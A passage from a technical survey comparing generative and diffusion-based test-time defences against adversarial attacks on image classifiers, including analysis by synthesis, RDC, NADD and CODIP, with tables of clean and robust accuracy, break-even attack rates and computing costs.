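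A full-gradient attack on a guided purifier must also differentiate through the guide's own gradient, which requires second derivatives, as with CODIP. Even Lin and colleagues' attacks took nearly 14 hours on four graphics cards for 512 images and one type of attack. Wang and colleagues tested DiffHammer on DiffPure, GDMP and a method that maximises the likelihood of the image, but not on AGDM. DiffPure's accuracy was ten points lower under DiffHammer than under PGD. A similar drop would put AGDM well below ordinary adversarial training, even if the attacker submitted each image only once.

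## Generative models that test every label

A purifier passes its output to a separate classifier, which can still be fooled by any part of the attack that survives. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, raised this objection to Defense-GAN and PixelDefend and proposed doing without the classifier. Their method fits a generative model to each label, measures how well each model can reproduce the image, and returns the label whose model does best. It runs one computation per label, as does CODIP, which returns the label that needs the shortest move. It also relies on a model of what images look like, as purification does.

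### One generative model per digit

Schott and colleagues call their method analysis by synthesis. They trained ten variational autoencoders on MNIST, one for each digit. A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short code, and a decoder, which turns a code back into an image. At test time the method uses only the decoders, because an attacker could fool an encoder like any other network. Leaving out constants, the score of label c for image x is

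ℓ_c(x) = max over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − ‖z‖² / 2 ],

where G_c(z) is the image that decoder c produces from code z, and σ sets the balance between the terms. The first term penalises a poor copy of x. The second penalises unusual codes, since training makes the codes follow a standard normal distribution. The score approximates a lower bound on the log-probability of x among images of digit c. For each label, the search tries 8,000 random codes and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps, which comes to about 80,000 decoder runs per image.

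Comparing distances in this way guarantees that no attack below a certain size can change the label. Without the penalty on codes, each distance is measured from x to the nearest image that a digit's decoder can produce, so moving x by ε changes it by at most ε. If the nearest possible "3" is 2 units away and the nearest image of any other digit is 5 units away, the attacker must move x by at least 1.5 units to change the label. With the penalty included, the mean guaranteed l2 radius was 0.69, assuming that every search finds the best code. The argument does not apply to CODIP, because its destinations depend on the starting image and can change abruptly when that image moves.

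Schott and colleagues ran many attacks on each model and counted an image as robust only if every attack failed. They also tested a version that first rounds every pixel to black or white. The l0 limit in the table is the number of pixels the attacker may change.

| Model | Clean | l2, 1.5 | l-infinity, 0.3 | l0, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Ordinary network, rounded pixels | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
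| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 53% | 22% | 34% |
| Adversarial training, l-infinity | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Analysis by synthesis, rounded pixels | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

Most of the robustness to l-infinity attacks comes from rounding pixels to black or white. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white already, so a change of 0.3 rarely moves one past the midpoint, and rounding alone raises an ordinary network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 64%. Rounding reduces robustness to l2 attacks, because the attacker can flip a pixel by moving it only halfway. An l2 limit of 1.5 allows nine such flips with rounding, compared with two full changes from black to white without it.

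The nearest-neighbour classifier, which returns the label of the closest training image, helps to separate the causes of the l2 result because it compares distances without a learned generative model. It keeps 53% accuracy, more than the adversarially trained network. The decoders presumably account for much of the rise from 53% to 80%, although the two models did not face exactly the same attacks.

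Schott and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could not compute gradients through the method's search, which may have given it an unfair advantage. They estimated gradients numerically, used attacks that need only the returned label, and designed an attack that repeatedly moves the image 1% of the way toward the reconstruction for the most likely wrong digit. Under this last attack alone, accuracy was 85% within the l2 limit.

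A better gradient is available, however. At the best code, a tiny change to the code has no first-order effect on the score, so an attacker can hold the codes fixed. The direction that most favours wrong label c over true label y is then

∇[ ℓ_c(x) − ℓ_y(x) ] = ( G_c(z_c) − G_y(z_y) ) / σ².

A step in this direction adds the strokes of the wrong digit and removes those of the right one, while the designed attack only moves the image toward the wrong digit's reconstruction. The formula also helps explain why many successful adversarial examples looked like something between two digits. An attack that used this gradient might lower the 80% figure.

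The method did not extend easily to photographs. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, it labelled only 54% of clean images correctly.

### Inverting a conditional generator

Alirezaei and Tasdizen (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion*, replaced the ten decoders with one GAN whose generator takes a label as well as a code. For each label c, they compute

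L_c(x) = min over z of [ ‖G(z, c) − x‖ − β log P(z) ]

and return the label with the smallest L_c. P(z) is the probability of the code under the distribution used in training, and log P(z) is averaged over the code's entries. The weight β is 0.5, and each search takes 200 gradient steps from each of ten random codes. Since −log P(z) grows with the squared length of a normally distributed code, the rule is very close to that of analysis by synthesis.

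Without the penalty on codes, clean accuracy on MNIST fell from 97.50% to 86.71%, presumably because an unusual enough code can make the generator produce one digit when given another digit's label.

Defense-GAN runs a similar search without a label, then passes the reconstruction to a classifier and does not use its distance from the input. Conditional inversion classifies by that distance, without a separate classifier. Alirezaei and Tasdizen argue that using the distance also gives attackers a usable gradient. Many inputs share the same nearest generated image, so a small change in x may barely change Defense-GAN's output, but it does change the distance to that image. This holds for changes that point away from the generator's range. A change along the range also moves the nearest image, so Defense-GAN's true gradient does not vanish in those directions.

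They tested the method under l-infinity attacks with ε = 0.3:

| Dataset | Clean | Black-box FGSM | White-box FGSM | White-box PGD | Adversarial training, white-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.50% | 95.63–96.09% | 86.38% | 85.77% | 92.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 84.48% | 72.13–77.56% | 41.80% | 36.92% | 71.70% |

The adversarial training figures come from an earlier paper. Alirezaei and Tasdizen also compare their 85.77% with the 55% that Defense-GAN kept under BPDA, but Athalye and colleagues measured that 55% under an l2 limit, so the two figures cannot be compared directly.

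The MNIST result is surprisingly high. Analysis by synthesis uses nearly the same rule, yet at the same l-infinity limit it kept only 8% accuracy under all attacks combined, and 34% under one-step FGSM with estimated gradients. The conditional GAN may be a better model of digits, but the attack may also have been weaker. Written in terms of L, its objective was to maximise the average over wrong labels c of

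max( 0, 1 + L_y(x) − L_c(x) ).

If every wrong label's loss exceeds the true label's by more than 1, this objective and its gradient are both zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. Whether this happened often depends on the scale of the distances in the program. An attack that maximised L_y minus the smallest wrong L_c would not have this problem.

### From a diffusion model to a classifier

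*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to colour photographs. Its Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC) uses a diffusion model that takes a label as an extra input when it predicts the noise in an image.

The derivation starts from Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of an image given a label into the probability of a label given the image:

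p(c|x) = p(x|c) p(c) / Σ_k p(x|k) p(k).

If all labels are equally common, p(c) cancels. A diffusion model cannot easily compute p(x|c), but its training loss gives a lower bound:

log p(x|c) ≥ −L_c(x) + C, where L_c(x) is the average of wₜ ‖ε̂(xₜ, t, c) − ε‖².

Here xₜ is a copy of x with noise ε added at step t, ε̂ is the network's prediction of that noise given label c, and wₜ is a weight. The average runs over steps and noise draws, and C is a small constant. Replacing each log-probability with its bound gives

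p(c|x) ≈ exp(−L_c(x)) / Σ_k exp(−L_k(x)).

The predicted label is therefore the one with the smallest noise-prediction error. Chen and colleagues justify replacing each log-probability with its bound by assuming that the gap between the two is close to zero. Larger gaps would not affect the prediction if they were equal across labels, because they would cancel, but unequal gaps can change it. If two labels have losses of 2.0 and 2.3, a difference of more than 0.3 between their gaps can reverse the ranking.

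Predicting the noise is equivalent to reconstructing the image. Subtracting the predicted noise from xₜ and undoing the scaling gives a reconstruction x̂_c, and

‖ε̂ − ε‖² = (αₜ / (1 − αₜ)) · ‖x̂_c − x‖².

The rule thus picks the label whose reconstructions are closest to x, using a weighted average over noise levels. A follow-up paper, *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024), writes the classifier in this form.

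This comparison alone kept only 35.94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under l-infinity attacks of 8/255. Chen and colleagues found that attacked images had much larger losses than they would under an ideal model. Lowering the loss for the true label might solve the problem, but the true label is unknown. RDC therefore lowers the loss of the diffusion model without a label, written L_∅:

P(x) = the image x̂ that minimises L_∅(x̂), subject to ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ 8/255 in the l-infinity norm.

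In practice it takes five gradient steps, each using one random noise level and one noise draw. The complete rule is

ŷ = the label c for which L_c(P(x)) is smallest.

P never uses a candidate label, so this first step is purification. The second step computes a loss for every label and replaces the base classifier.

Computing each label's loss separately takes almost ten seconds per CIFAR-10 image. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a version of the network that outputs the noise predictions for all ten labels at once, which reduced the time to 1.43 seconds. They tested this faster version on 512 images:

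| Defence | Clean | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 0.5 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, l-infinity | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
| Adversarial training, l2 | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% | 5.08% |
| DiffPure | 90.97% | 44.53% | 72.65% | 12.89% |
| Label comparison alone | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% |
| RDC | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |

Both adversarially trained classifiers used extra training images generated by a diffusion model. Under l-infinity attacks, RDC beat the stronger one by 4.77 points, or 24 images. On CIFAR-100, RDC had 80.47% clean accuracy and 53.12% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 75.22% and 42.67% for the best adversarially trained classifier, but this test used only 128 images. On 256 images from Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, RDC had 87.50% clean accuracy and 58.40% accuracy at 4/255. The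 best adversarially trained classifier had 56.64% at 4/255, a difference of four or five images.

Chen and colleagues also derived the best possible diffusion model for a fixed set of labelled images, and the resulting classifier kept 100% accuracy under both l-infinity and l2 attacks. They take this as evidence that better density estimates lead to robustness. However, they fitted the model to the test images as well as the training images. It compares an input with stored images much as a nearest-neighbour classifier does, so an attacked image only has to stay close to its stored original to be classified correctly. The result is therefore weak evidence of robustness on new images.

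### What each part contributes

Chen and colleagues combined different purifying steps with either an ordinary classifier or the label comparison. All the figures below are for CIFAR-10 under l-infinity attacks of 8/255. In the two likelihood rows, the label comparison uses the slower network:

| Purifying step | With an ordinary classifier | With the label comparison |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.94% |
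| Likelihood, averaged over all noise levels | 2.34% | 73.24% |
| Likelihood, one random noise level per step | 71.68% | 80.07% |
| DiffPure | 53.52% | 69.92% |

Under these attacks, the label comparison beats the ordinary classifier after every purifying step, and each purifying step improves the label comparison. In the second row, purification and the label comparison work far better together than either does alone. This may be because purification moves the image to where the diffusion model is accurate, which helps a classifier built from that model more than it helps a separate network. DiffPure's 53.52% is nine points above its figure in the main comparison, presumably because the attack was weaker, so the last row is less reliable.

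Training the network to remove noise seems to be essential for robustness, because comparing labels is not enough by itself. While developing the faster network, Chen and colleagues trained one version to classify images directly, using the cross-entropy loss instead of the usual noise-prediction loss. It still compared noise-prediction errors across labels and reached 82.48% clean accuracy, but it had no robustness, and the images it generated looked like noise.

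Not every generative model provides robustness. SBGC, an earlier classifier that computes each label's likelihood from a score-based model, had 95.04% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under attack. JEM, which uses an energy-based model, had 8.20% accuracy under attack. Unlike SBGC, RDC compares labels by averaging reconstruction errors over many noisy copies of the image, which may make the result harder to change with a small perturbation.

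### How far the attacks test RDC

The 35.94% accuracy for the label comparison alone is the best-supported figure, because AutoAttack can differentiate through that step directly. The 75.67% for the full method relies on BPDA, which here replaces the purifying step with the identity function when computing gradients. This approximation overestimated DiffPure's accuracy by more than 30 points, although DiffPure takes about a hundred steps and RDC's purifier takes only five.

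Chen and colleagues checked the approximation with exact gradients, which need second derivatives, but had enough memory for only one purifying step. Accuracy was 69.53% with exact gradients and 69.92% with BPDA, a difference of two images. A single purifying step raised accuracy by more than 30 points even under the exact-gradient attack, which is the best evidence that purification does more than break BPDA. The check does not establish that BPDA matches exact gradients over five steps.

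Randomness is a larger concern. As the table above shows, the likelihood purifier in front of an ordinary classifier kept 2.34% accuracy when it averaged over all noise levels and 71.68% when it drew one at random at each step. Chen and colleagues believe the random draws smooth out the weak points that attacks exploit. The random version also lowered clean accuracy from 95.04% to 87.89%, so it changes the images more. But the same pattern would appear if the randomness mainly prevented the attack from finding a good direction.

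They measured how much the gradients varied between repeated runs and found that DiffPure's gradients were more than 640 times as random as RDC's. Averaging the gradients over five or ten draws did not change RDC's accuracy on 64 images. Noisy gradients are therefore unlikely to explain the full method's result, but a consistent error still might, because BPDA can give nearly the same wrong direction on every run.

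Chen and colleagues also tested the two diffusion defences differently, using AutoAttack on RDC but 200 steps of PGD on DiffPure, with exact gradients averaged over ten draws. When Lee and Kim switched from AutoAttack to a similar PGD attack, DiffPure's accuracy fell by almost 17 points. Part of RDC's 31-point lead over DiffPure may therefore come from the difference in attacks.

Several other results suggest that some of the attacks were ineffective:

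- StAdv left the label comparison's accuracy at exactly its clean value of 93.55%, although the l-infinity attack reduced it to 35.94%. The claim that RDC beats other defences by more than 30 points on average depends heavily on StAdv.
- An attack that tried to match the class scores of an image from another class left RDC with 90.04% accuracy, slightly above its clean accuracy.
- A third attack looked for adversarial images that already had a low loss, so that purification would leave them alone. It left 77.54%, more than the standard attack did, even though it counted a success at any of three settings, one of which dropped the extra term.

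A stronger test would run PGD with exact gradients through all five purifying steps, recomputing intermediate results to save memory, as Li and co-workers did for DiffPure. Testers could also fix the random numbers. Yuezhang and Wei found that DiffPure's accuracy was 23.7% when adversarial images were tested on the random draw they were optimised for, and 77.4% on a different draw. If these two figures were close for RDC, that would show that its robustness does not depend on hiding the draw from the attacker.

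### Later work on generative classifiers

The main objection to RDC has been the amount of computation it needs. *ADBM* estimates that RDC needs several hundred times as much computation at inference as a purifier with one reverse step, and adds that RDC only classifies images, whereas a purifier can be placed in front of other systems. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) report that diffusion classifiers are robust to attacks and to misleading correlations in the training data, but that their computation grows with the number of labels, which makes a full evaluation on ImageNet impractical. RDC does not qualify for RobustBench, the usual public ranking of robust classifiers, which excludes defences that use randomness or optimisation at test time.

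*Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) replaces the diffusion model with a visual autoregressive model, which generates an image in stages from coarse to fine.

Another approach is to drop the comparison across labels. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains a small classifier on the internal features of an unchanged diffusion model. It requires little computation and reports meaningful robustness, though less than adversarial training provides. Huang and colleagues found that this approach became much less robust under EOT. They then fixed the noise used to extract the features and trained a linear classifier on those features. This classifier withstood small attacks better than an ordinary network but fell well short of an adversarially trained one. The result suggests that learning to remove noise produces somewhat robust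 features even without a comparison across labels. Huang and colleagues therefore use the features only to guide adversarial training, so predictions need no extra computation.

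## Clean accuracy, robustness and computing cost compared

Nearly every test-time defence mislabels some clean images that its base classifier gets right. Purification does this when it removes the features that identify the class. Label-by-label refinement does it because it replaces the classifier's decision rule with one that sometimes changes a correct label.

### Where the clean accuracy goes

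Noise erases small details before large ones. Suppose that two species of bird differ only in one marking, and that swapping one marking for the other changes the image by an l2 length of D. Once a diffusion purifier has added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ per value, the noisy image lies closer to the wrong version with probability

Φ(−D / 2σ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. DiffPure's usual CIFAR-10 setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.34 on pixel values from −1 to 1. The probability is then 0.2% if D is 2, but 23% if D is 0.5. With so small a marking, the denoiser will often restore the wrong one.

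Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, illustrate the problem with a photograph of a panda and a stick of bamboo. When they used the type of diffusion model behind DiffPure, the bamboo began to disappear at a noise level of 4, and they could no longer recognise the panda at 16.

Other generative models face the same conflict between copying the image and removing the attack. The glasses-recognition results of Nie and colleagues, under BPDA with EOT at 16/255, show this once clean accuracy stands beside robust accuracy:

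| Purifier | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 99.43% | 0.00% |
| GAN, encoder followed by a search over codes | 99.37% | 26.37% |
| GAN, search alone | 97.76% | 10.80% |
| GAN, encoder alone | 93.95% | 75.00% |
| DiffPure, t* = 0.4 | 93.87% | 89.47% |

The autoencoder presumably reproduces its input almost exactly, including the adversarial perturbation. The two purifiers with the lowest clean accuracy are the most robust, though BPDA is a weak attack on DiffPure and probably overstates its robustness here.

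CODIP's clean errors come from comparing distances. On the l2-trained ResNet-50, it lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.83% to 87.40%, so it makes at least 343 correct predictions wrong among the 10,000 test images. Blau and colleagues' results suggest that the loss grows with the number of labels, from 2.3 to 3.6 points on CIFAR-10 to between 7.2 and 9.3 on CIFAR-100. Keeping only the ten most likely labels reduces the CIFAR-100 loss to between 4.5 and 6.7 points.

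Part of DiffPure's loss in clean accuracy comes from random sampling, and averaging over many runs can reduce it. CODIP has no random step, so repeating it gives the same errors. CODIP also needs an adversarially trained classifier, which is less accurate on clean images. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network labels about 95% of clean images correctly, and more than half of the drop from there to 87.40% occurs before CODIP runs.

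### How common attacks must be

Whether a loss of clean accuracy is worth accepting depends on how many inputs someone has attacked. If that share is p, then

overall accuracy = (1 − p) · clean accuracy + p · robust accuracy.

Let L be the clean accuracy that a defence loses and G the robust accuracy that it gains. The defence raises overall accuracy once p exceeds

L / (L + G).

For CODIP on the l2-trained ResNet-50, L is 3.43 points. Under l-infinity attacks of 8/255 the reported gain is 22.62 points, so the break-even share is 3.43 / 26.05, or about 13%. Under l2 attacks of 0.5 the gain is only 9.42 points and the share rises to 27%. The same calculation for other classifiers gives:

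| Base classifier and its training | Labels kept | Attack | L | G | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16, l-infinity 8/255 | All | l-infinity, 8/255 | 2.91 | 6.14 | 32% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16, l-infinity 8/255 | All | l-infinity, 8/255 | 9.32 | 7.76 | 55% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16, l-infinity 8/255 | 10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 6.68 | 9.19 | 42% |
| ImageNet, WRN-50-2, l2 3.0 | 20 | l2, 3.0 | 3.64 | 15.08 | 19% |
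| ImageNet, ResNet-50, l-infinity 4/255 | 20 | l-infinity, 4/255 | 6.67 | 11.49 | 37% |

These shares rely on CODIP's reported robust accuracy, which may be too high because the attacks targeted only the base classifier. If the true gain on the ResNet-50 were 2 points, close to what CODIP gained against attacks made on other models, the break-even share would be 63%. If there were no gain, CODIP would lower overall accuracy at any p below 100%.

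Few services receive attacks on 13% of their inputs. At p = 1%, the reported l-infinity figures give an overall accuracy of 90.2% without CODIP and 87.0% with it. However, the formula weights all errors equally, and an error caused by an attacker may do more harm than an ordinary one. If it does ten times as much harm, the break-even share of attacked inputs falls from 13% to 1.5%.

Compared with adversarial training, purification often has higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy, so it does better when attacks are rare. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, Lee and Kim measured 97.85% clean accuracy for DiffPure and 34.30% accuracy under attacks of 8/255. The best adversarially trained classifier in their comparison had 94.15% clean accuracy and 60.90% under attack. DiffPure therefore has higher overall accuracy when fewer than about 12% of inputs are attacked.

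### Adjusting the trade-off

All these defences have settings that trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy without retraining. These are the step size α and penalty weight γ in CODIP, the noise time t* in DiffPure, and the number of search steps L in Defense-GAN. The table shows the effect of one change to each setting. Its last column gives the share of inputs that must be attacked before the change raises overall accuracy.

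| Change | Clean | Robust | Attack | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODIP, CIFAR-10: α from 0.1 to 0.5 | 84.86% → 82.14% | 66.96% → 67.85% | l-infinity 8/255, base classifier only | 75% |
| CODIP, CIFAR-10: γ from 300 to 100 | 84.86% → 81.33% | 53.32% → 57.05% | l2 1.0, base classifier only | 49% |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10: t* from 0.075 to 0.1 | 91.03% → 89.02% | 77.43% → 81.40% | l-infinity 8/255, BPDA with EOT | 34% |
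| Diffusion purification, ImageNet: two rounds instead of one | 64.80% → 59.06% | 19.84% → 25.00% | l-infinity 4/255, PGD with EOT | 53% |
| Defense-GAN, MNIST: steps from 1,600 to 400 | 99.67% → 98.08% | 90.08% → 93.07% | FGSM 0.3, substitute network | 35% |

The attacks differ too much to rank the defences by the last column, but some settings are poor trade-offs even by their designers' own figures. For example, raising CODIP's step size to 0.5 lowers clean accuracy by three points for every point gained under l-infinity attacks.

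CODIP's step size works as a control only over part of its range. In the ablations, step sizes of 0.05 and 1.0 both give lower clean and robust accuracy than 0.1. A user also has to tune CODIP's two settings, α and γ, together, because they interact. When Blau and colleagues vary γ on an ImageNet classifier, they get a different curve for each of three α values.

The curve for t* is more regular, but the best t* depends on the attack. In the experiments of Nie and colleagues, robust accuracy against StAdv peaks at 0.15, the highest of the three values. They report peaks at 0.075 for l-infinity attacks and 0.1 for l2 attacks, but they probably swapped these two numbers, because their main tests use 0.1 for l-infinity and 0.075 for l2, and they explain that l2 attacks need the least noise.

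Defense-GAN's search steps work in the opposite direction from t*, since more steps favour clean accuracy.

### NADD: more noise without losing the image

Nguyen and colleagues tried to escape the conflict between noise and content by adding far more noise and then steering the image back. On CIFAR-10, NADD starts with noise of standard deviation 16, nearly fifty times DiffPure's level relative to the image. At each reverse step it mixes the diffusion model's output with a copy of the input:

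new image = (1 − w) · (ordinary denoising step) + w · (x + u).

Here x is the input, attacked or not, and u is a vector with a random direction and a length between 0.75 and 1.0. The targets x + u therefore lie in a ring around the input, and Nguyen and colleagues call the step a ring proximity correction. They want the result close enough to x to preserve the object but far enough to remove the attack. The correction stops when the noise level falls to 0.585, and the diffusion model completes the remaining steps without it. The method also adds a little fresh noise at every reverse step.

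The weight w depends on the noise level t as

w = ( (t − t_min) / t_max )^β, with β = 0.03.

Because the exponent is so small, w stays close to 1. If t_max is 80, the usual maximum for this type of model, w is about 0.95 at the start and 0.86 when the correction stops. The first corrected step therefore replaces about 95% of the noisy image with a lightly altered copy of the input, and almost none of the starting noise remains after a few steps. This replacement is largely why NADD preserves the image at high noise levels.

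When the input has been attacked, this correction also restores the attack. Adding u does not cancel it, because an l-infinity change of 8/255 can have an l2 length of 1.74, which is longer than u, and a random direction in 3,072 dimensions is almost at right angles to the attack. The attack therefore has to disappear mainly after the correction stops. The ablations of Nguyen and colleagues are consistent with this. When they never stopped the correction, robust accuracy was close to zero. Stopping it at a higher noise level raised robust accuracy under l-infinity attacks and lowered clean accuracy, the same trade-off that t* controls in DiffPure.

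They also varied the starting noise from 0.5 to 32. Robust accuracy was highest at 16 and clean accuracy hardly changed, which they take as evidence that more noise helps. But a run that starts at 0.5 is already below the stopping level, so it receives no correction. The experiment therefore changes both the noise and the amount of correction, and cannot separate their effects.

A theorem in the paper supports the ring only weakly. It shows that, with suitable weights, the image is very likely to be within the outer radius of the input when the correction stops. With 38 steps, however, it guarantees only about a 0.5% probability that the image is outside the inner radius, and only if that radius is below about 0.005, whereas the experiments use 0.75.

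On CIFAR-10 with a WRN-28-10 classifier, NADD has 90.22% clean accuracy and 59.52% accuracy under PGD with EOT at 8/255, compared with 90.16% and 55.82% for Lee and Kim's eight-round schedule. Under l2 attacks of 0.5, NADD's accuracy is 85.30% against PGD and 81.03% against AutoAttack. The lower figure is below the corresponding 83.59% for Lee and Kim's schedule.

Nguyen and colleagues claim a record on ImageNet for NADD, with 44.23% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, against 42.15% for Lee and Kim. But Lee and Kim's figure comes from PGD with EOT. On CIFAR-10, NADD's accuracy was 11.6 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, so testing it with PGD on ImageNet could easily reverse the order. Both groups also used only 512 images, which gives each figure a sampling error of about two points. NADD's clean accuracy of 76.23% is about 5 points above that of DiffPure and of Lee and Kim's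 schedule, and this result is firmer because it does not depend on the attack.

### Computing cost

Computing a gradient usually takes about as long as three forward passes, so CODIP's 300 gradient computations for a CIFAR-10 image (30 steps for each of 10 labels) require roughly 900 times as much computation as the base classifier. Blau and colleagues measured smaller slowdowns because a graphics card can refine the image toward several labels at once, and only the 30 steps have to run in sequence.

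| Defence | Dataset | Steps in sequence | Separate runs | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODIP, all labels | CIFAR-10 | 30 | 10 | 126–240 × base classifier |
| CODIP, top 5 | CIFAR-10 | 30 | 5 | 119–144 × |
| CODIP, all labels | CIFAR-100 | 30 | 100 | 1,017–1,776 × |
| CODIP, top 10 | CIFAR-100 | 30 | 10 | 123–246 × |
| CODIP, top 20 | ImageNet | 30 | 20 | 133 × |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 50 | 10 | 0.17 seconds |
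| DiffPure | ImageNet | 100 | 1 | 4.13 seconds |
| Lee and Kim's schedule | ImageNet | 620 | 10 | 46.98 seconds for one run |
| NADD | ImageNet | 29 | 1 | 1.08 seconds |

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, CODIP takes 144 times as long as the base classifier, and halving the number of labels doesn't reduce that time. Halving them does double the number of images that fit in the GPU's memory, from 150 to 300. Blau and colleagues timed one image at a time, though, and on a busy server that could otherwise fill the GPU with other images, each extra label would add its full computing time.

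Diffusion purification takes the same time regardless of the number of labels. That time depends on the number of noise steps and the size of the diffusion model, which is usually much larger than the classifier. Nie and colleagues consider DiffPure too slow for real-time tasks. NADD is nearly four times faster than DiffPure. By the times in the table, it is also 43 times faster than one run of Lee and Kim's schedule, though Nguyen and colleagues give the speed-up as 47 times. Lee and Kim's published accuracy is an average over ten such runs, so the full difference in computing time is larger.

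The running times of the two families cannot be compared directly, because Blau and colleagues report multiples of the base classifier's time on one type of GPU, while Nguyen and colleagues report seconds on a faster one. If a ResNet-50 took 10 milliseconds per ImageNet photograph, CODIP's pruned version would need about 1.3 seconds, close to NADD's time and well below DiffPure's.

The defences also differ in how much training they need before deployment. CODIP needs an adversarially trained classifier, and purification needs a diffusion model. Nguyen and colleagues trained their ImageNet diffusion model on 64 graphics cards, with 917,000 updates of 2,048 images each, although anyone who can use a public model avoids this step. Adversarial training alone adds nothing to the time per prediction.

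Slow defences also take a long time to test. Lee and Kim estimate that 200 steps of PGD through 30 network calls, with 20 random draws per step, take almost ten days on one GPU. This helps explain why tests of purifiers often use only 512 images.

### The results side by side

The next table separates attacks on the base classifier from attacks on the full defence. The last three rows are adversarially trained classifiers without a test-time defence, so the two kinds of attack are the same for them. Where a defence has results under several attacks, the table gives the lowest.

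| Attack aimed at | Defence | Dataset and limit | Classifier | Attack | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base classifier | CODIP | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | ResNet-50, l2-trained | AutoAttack | 87.40% | 51.66% |
| Base classifier | CODIP | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | WRN-70-16, l-infinity-trained | AutoAttack | 88.18% | 72.02% |
| Base classifier | CODIP | CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | WRN-28-10, l2-trained | AutoAttack | 88.23% | 85.56% |
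| Base classifier | CODIP, top 20 | ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | ResNet-50, l-infinity-trained | AutoAttack | 55.75% | 40.45% |
| Full defence | DiffPure | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | WRN-28-10 | PGD with EOT | 90.07% | 46.84% |
| Full defence | Lee and Kim's schedule | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | WRN-28-10 | PGD with EOT | 90.16% | 55.82% |
| Full defence | NADD | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | WRN-28-10 | PGD with EOT | 90.22% | 59.52% |
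| Full defence | AGDM | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | WRN-28-10 | PGD with EOT | about 90% | 64.06% |
| Full defence | RDC | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | Diffusion model | AutoAttack with BPDA | 89.85% | 75.67% |
| Full defence | DiffPure | CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | WRN-28-10 | PGD with EOT | 91.41% | 79.45% |
| Full defence | Lee and Kim's schedule | CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | WRN-28-10 | PGD with EOT | 90.16% | 83.59% |
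| Full defence | NADD | CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | WRN-28-10 | AutoAttack | 93.26% | 81.03% |
| Full defence | DiffPure | ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | ResNet-50 | PGD with EOT | 71.48% | 38.71% |
| Full defence | Lee and Kim's schedule | ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | ResNet-50 | PGD with EOT | 70.74% | 42.15% |
| Full defence | NADD | ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | ResNet-50 | AutoAttack | 76.23% | 44.23% |
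| Classifier alone | Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | WRN-70-16 | AutoAttack | 93.36% | 70.90% |
| Classifier alone | Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | WRN-70-16 | AutoAttack | 95.90% | 84.77% |
| Classifier alone | Adversarial training | ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | ResNet-50 | AutoAttack | 64.02% | 37.89% |

On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained classifier beats all four purifiers in the table on both clean and robust accuracy under l-infinity attacks, so it is the better choice whatever share of inputs is attacked. Its larger network does not explain the gap, because with a WRN-70-16 as the base classifier, NADD's robust accuracy is still only 60.01% and that of Lee and Kim's schedule 56.88%. The highest robust accuracy for adversarial training in Lin and colleagues' 2024 comparison is 71.07%, slightly above the figure in the table. Since RobustBench still accepts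 new classifiers, 71.07% is best read as a minimum for what adversarial training can now achieve.

CODIP's robust accuracy of 72.02% is 1.1 points above the yardstick's 70.90%, but its clean accuracy is 5.2 points lower. Even if these figures are taken at face value, CODIP would classify more inputs correctly overall only if more than 82% of them were attacked. RDC has the highest robust accuracy under l-infinity attacks, but that figure depends on BPDA and may be too high.

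Purification compares better on ImageNet, where Lee and Kim's schedule beats the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on both clean and robust accuracy. Stronger robust classifiers exist, but their results are hard to compare with these. For example, Blau and colleagues list an adversarially trained transformer with 89.55% clean accuracy and 63.80% robust accuracy at 4/255, measured on a smaller and easier set of photographs.

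### Attacks not used in training

Adversarial training can fail completely against a different kind of attack. Nie and colleagues list a ResNet-50 trained against StAdv that keeps 53.9% accuracy under that attack, 0.1% under l-infinity attacks of 8/255 and 0.2% under l2 attacks of 1.0. Test-time defences promise to do better, and both CODIP and DiffPure have results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at these limits:

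| Defence | Attack aimed at | Clean | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 1.0 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODIP, l2-trained classifier | Base classifier | 87.40% | 51.66% | 59.82% | – |
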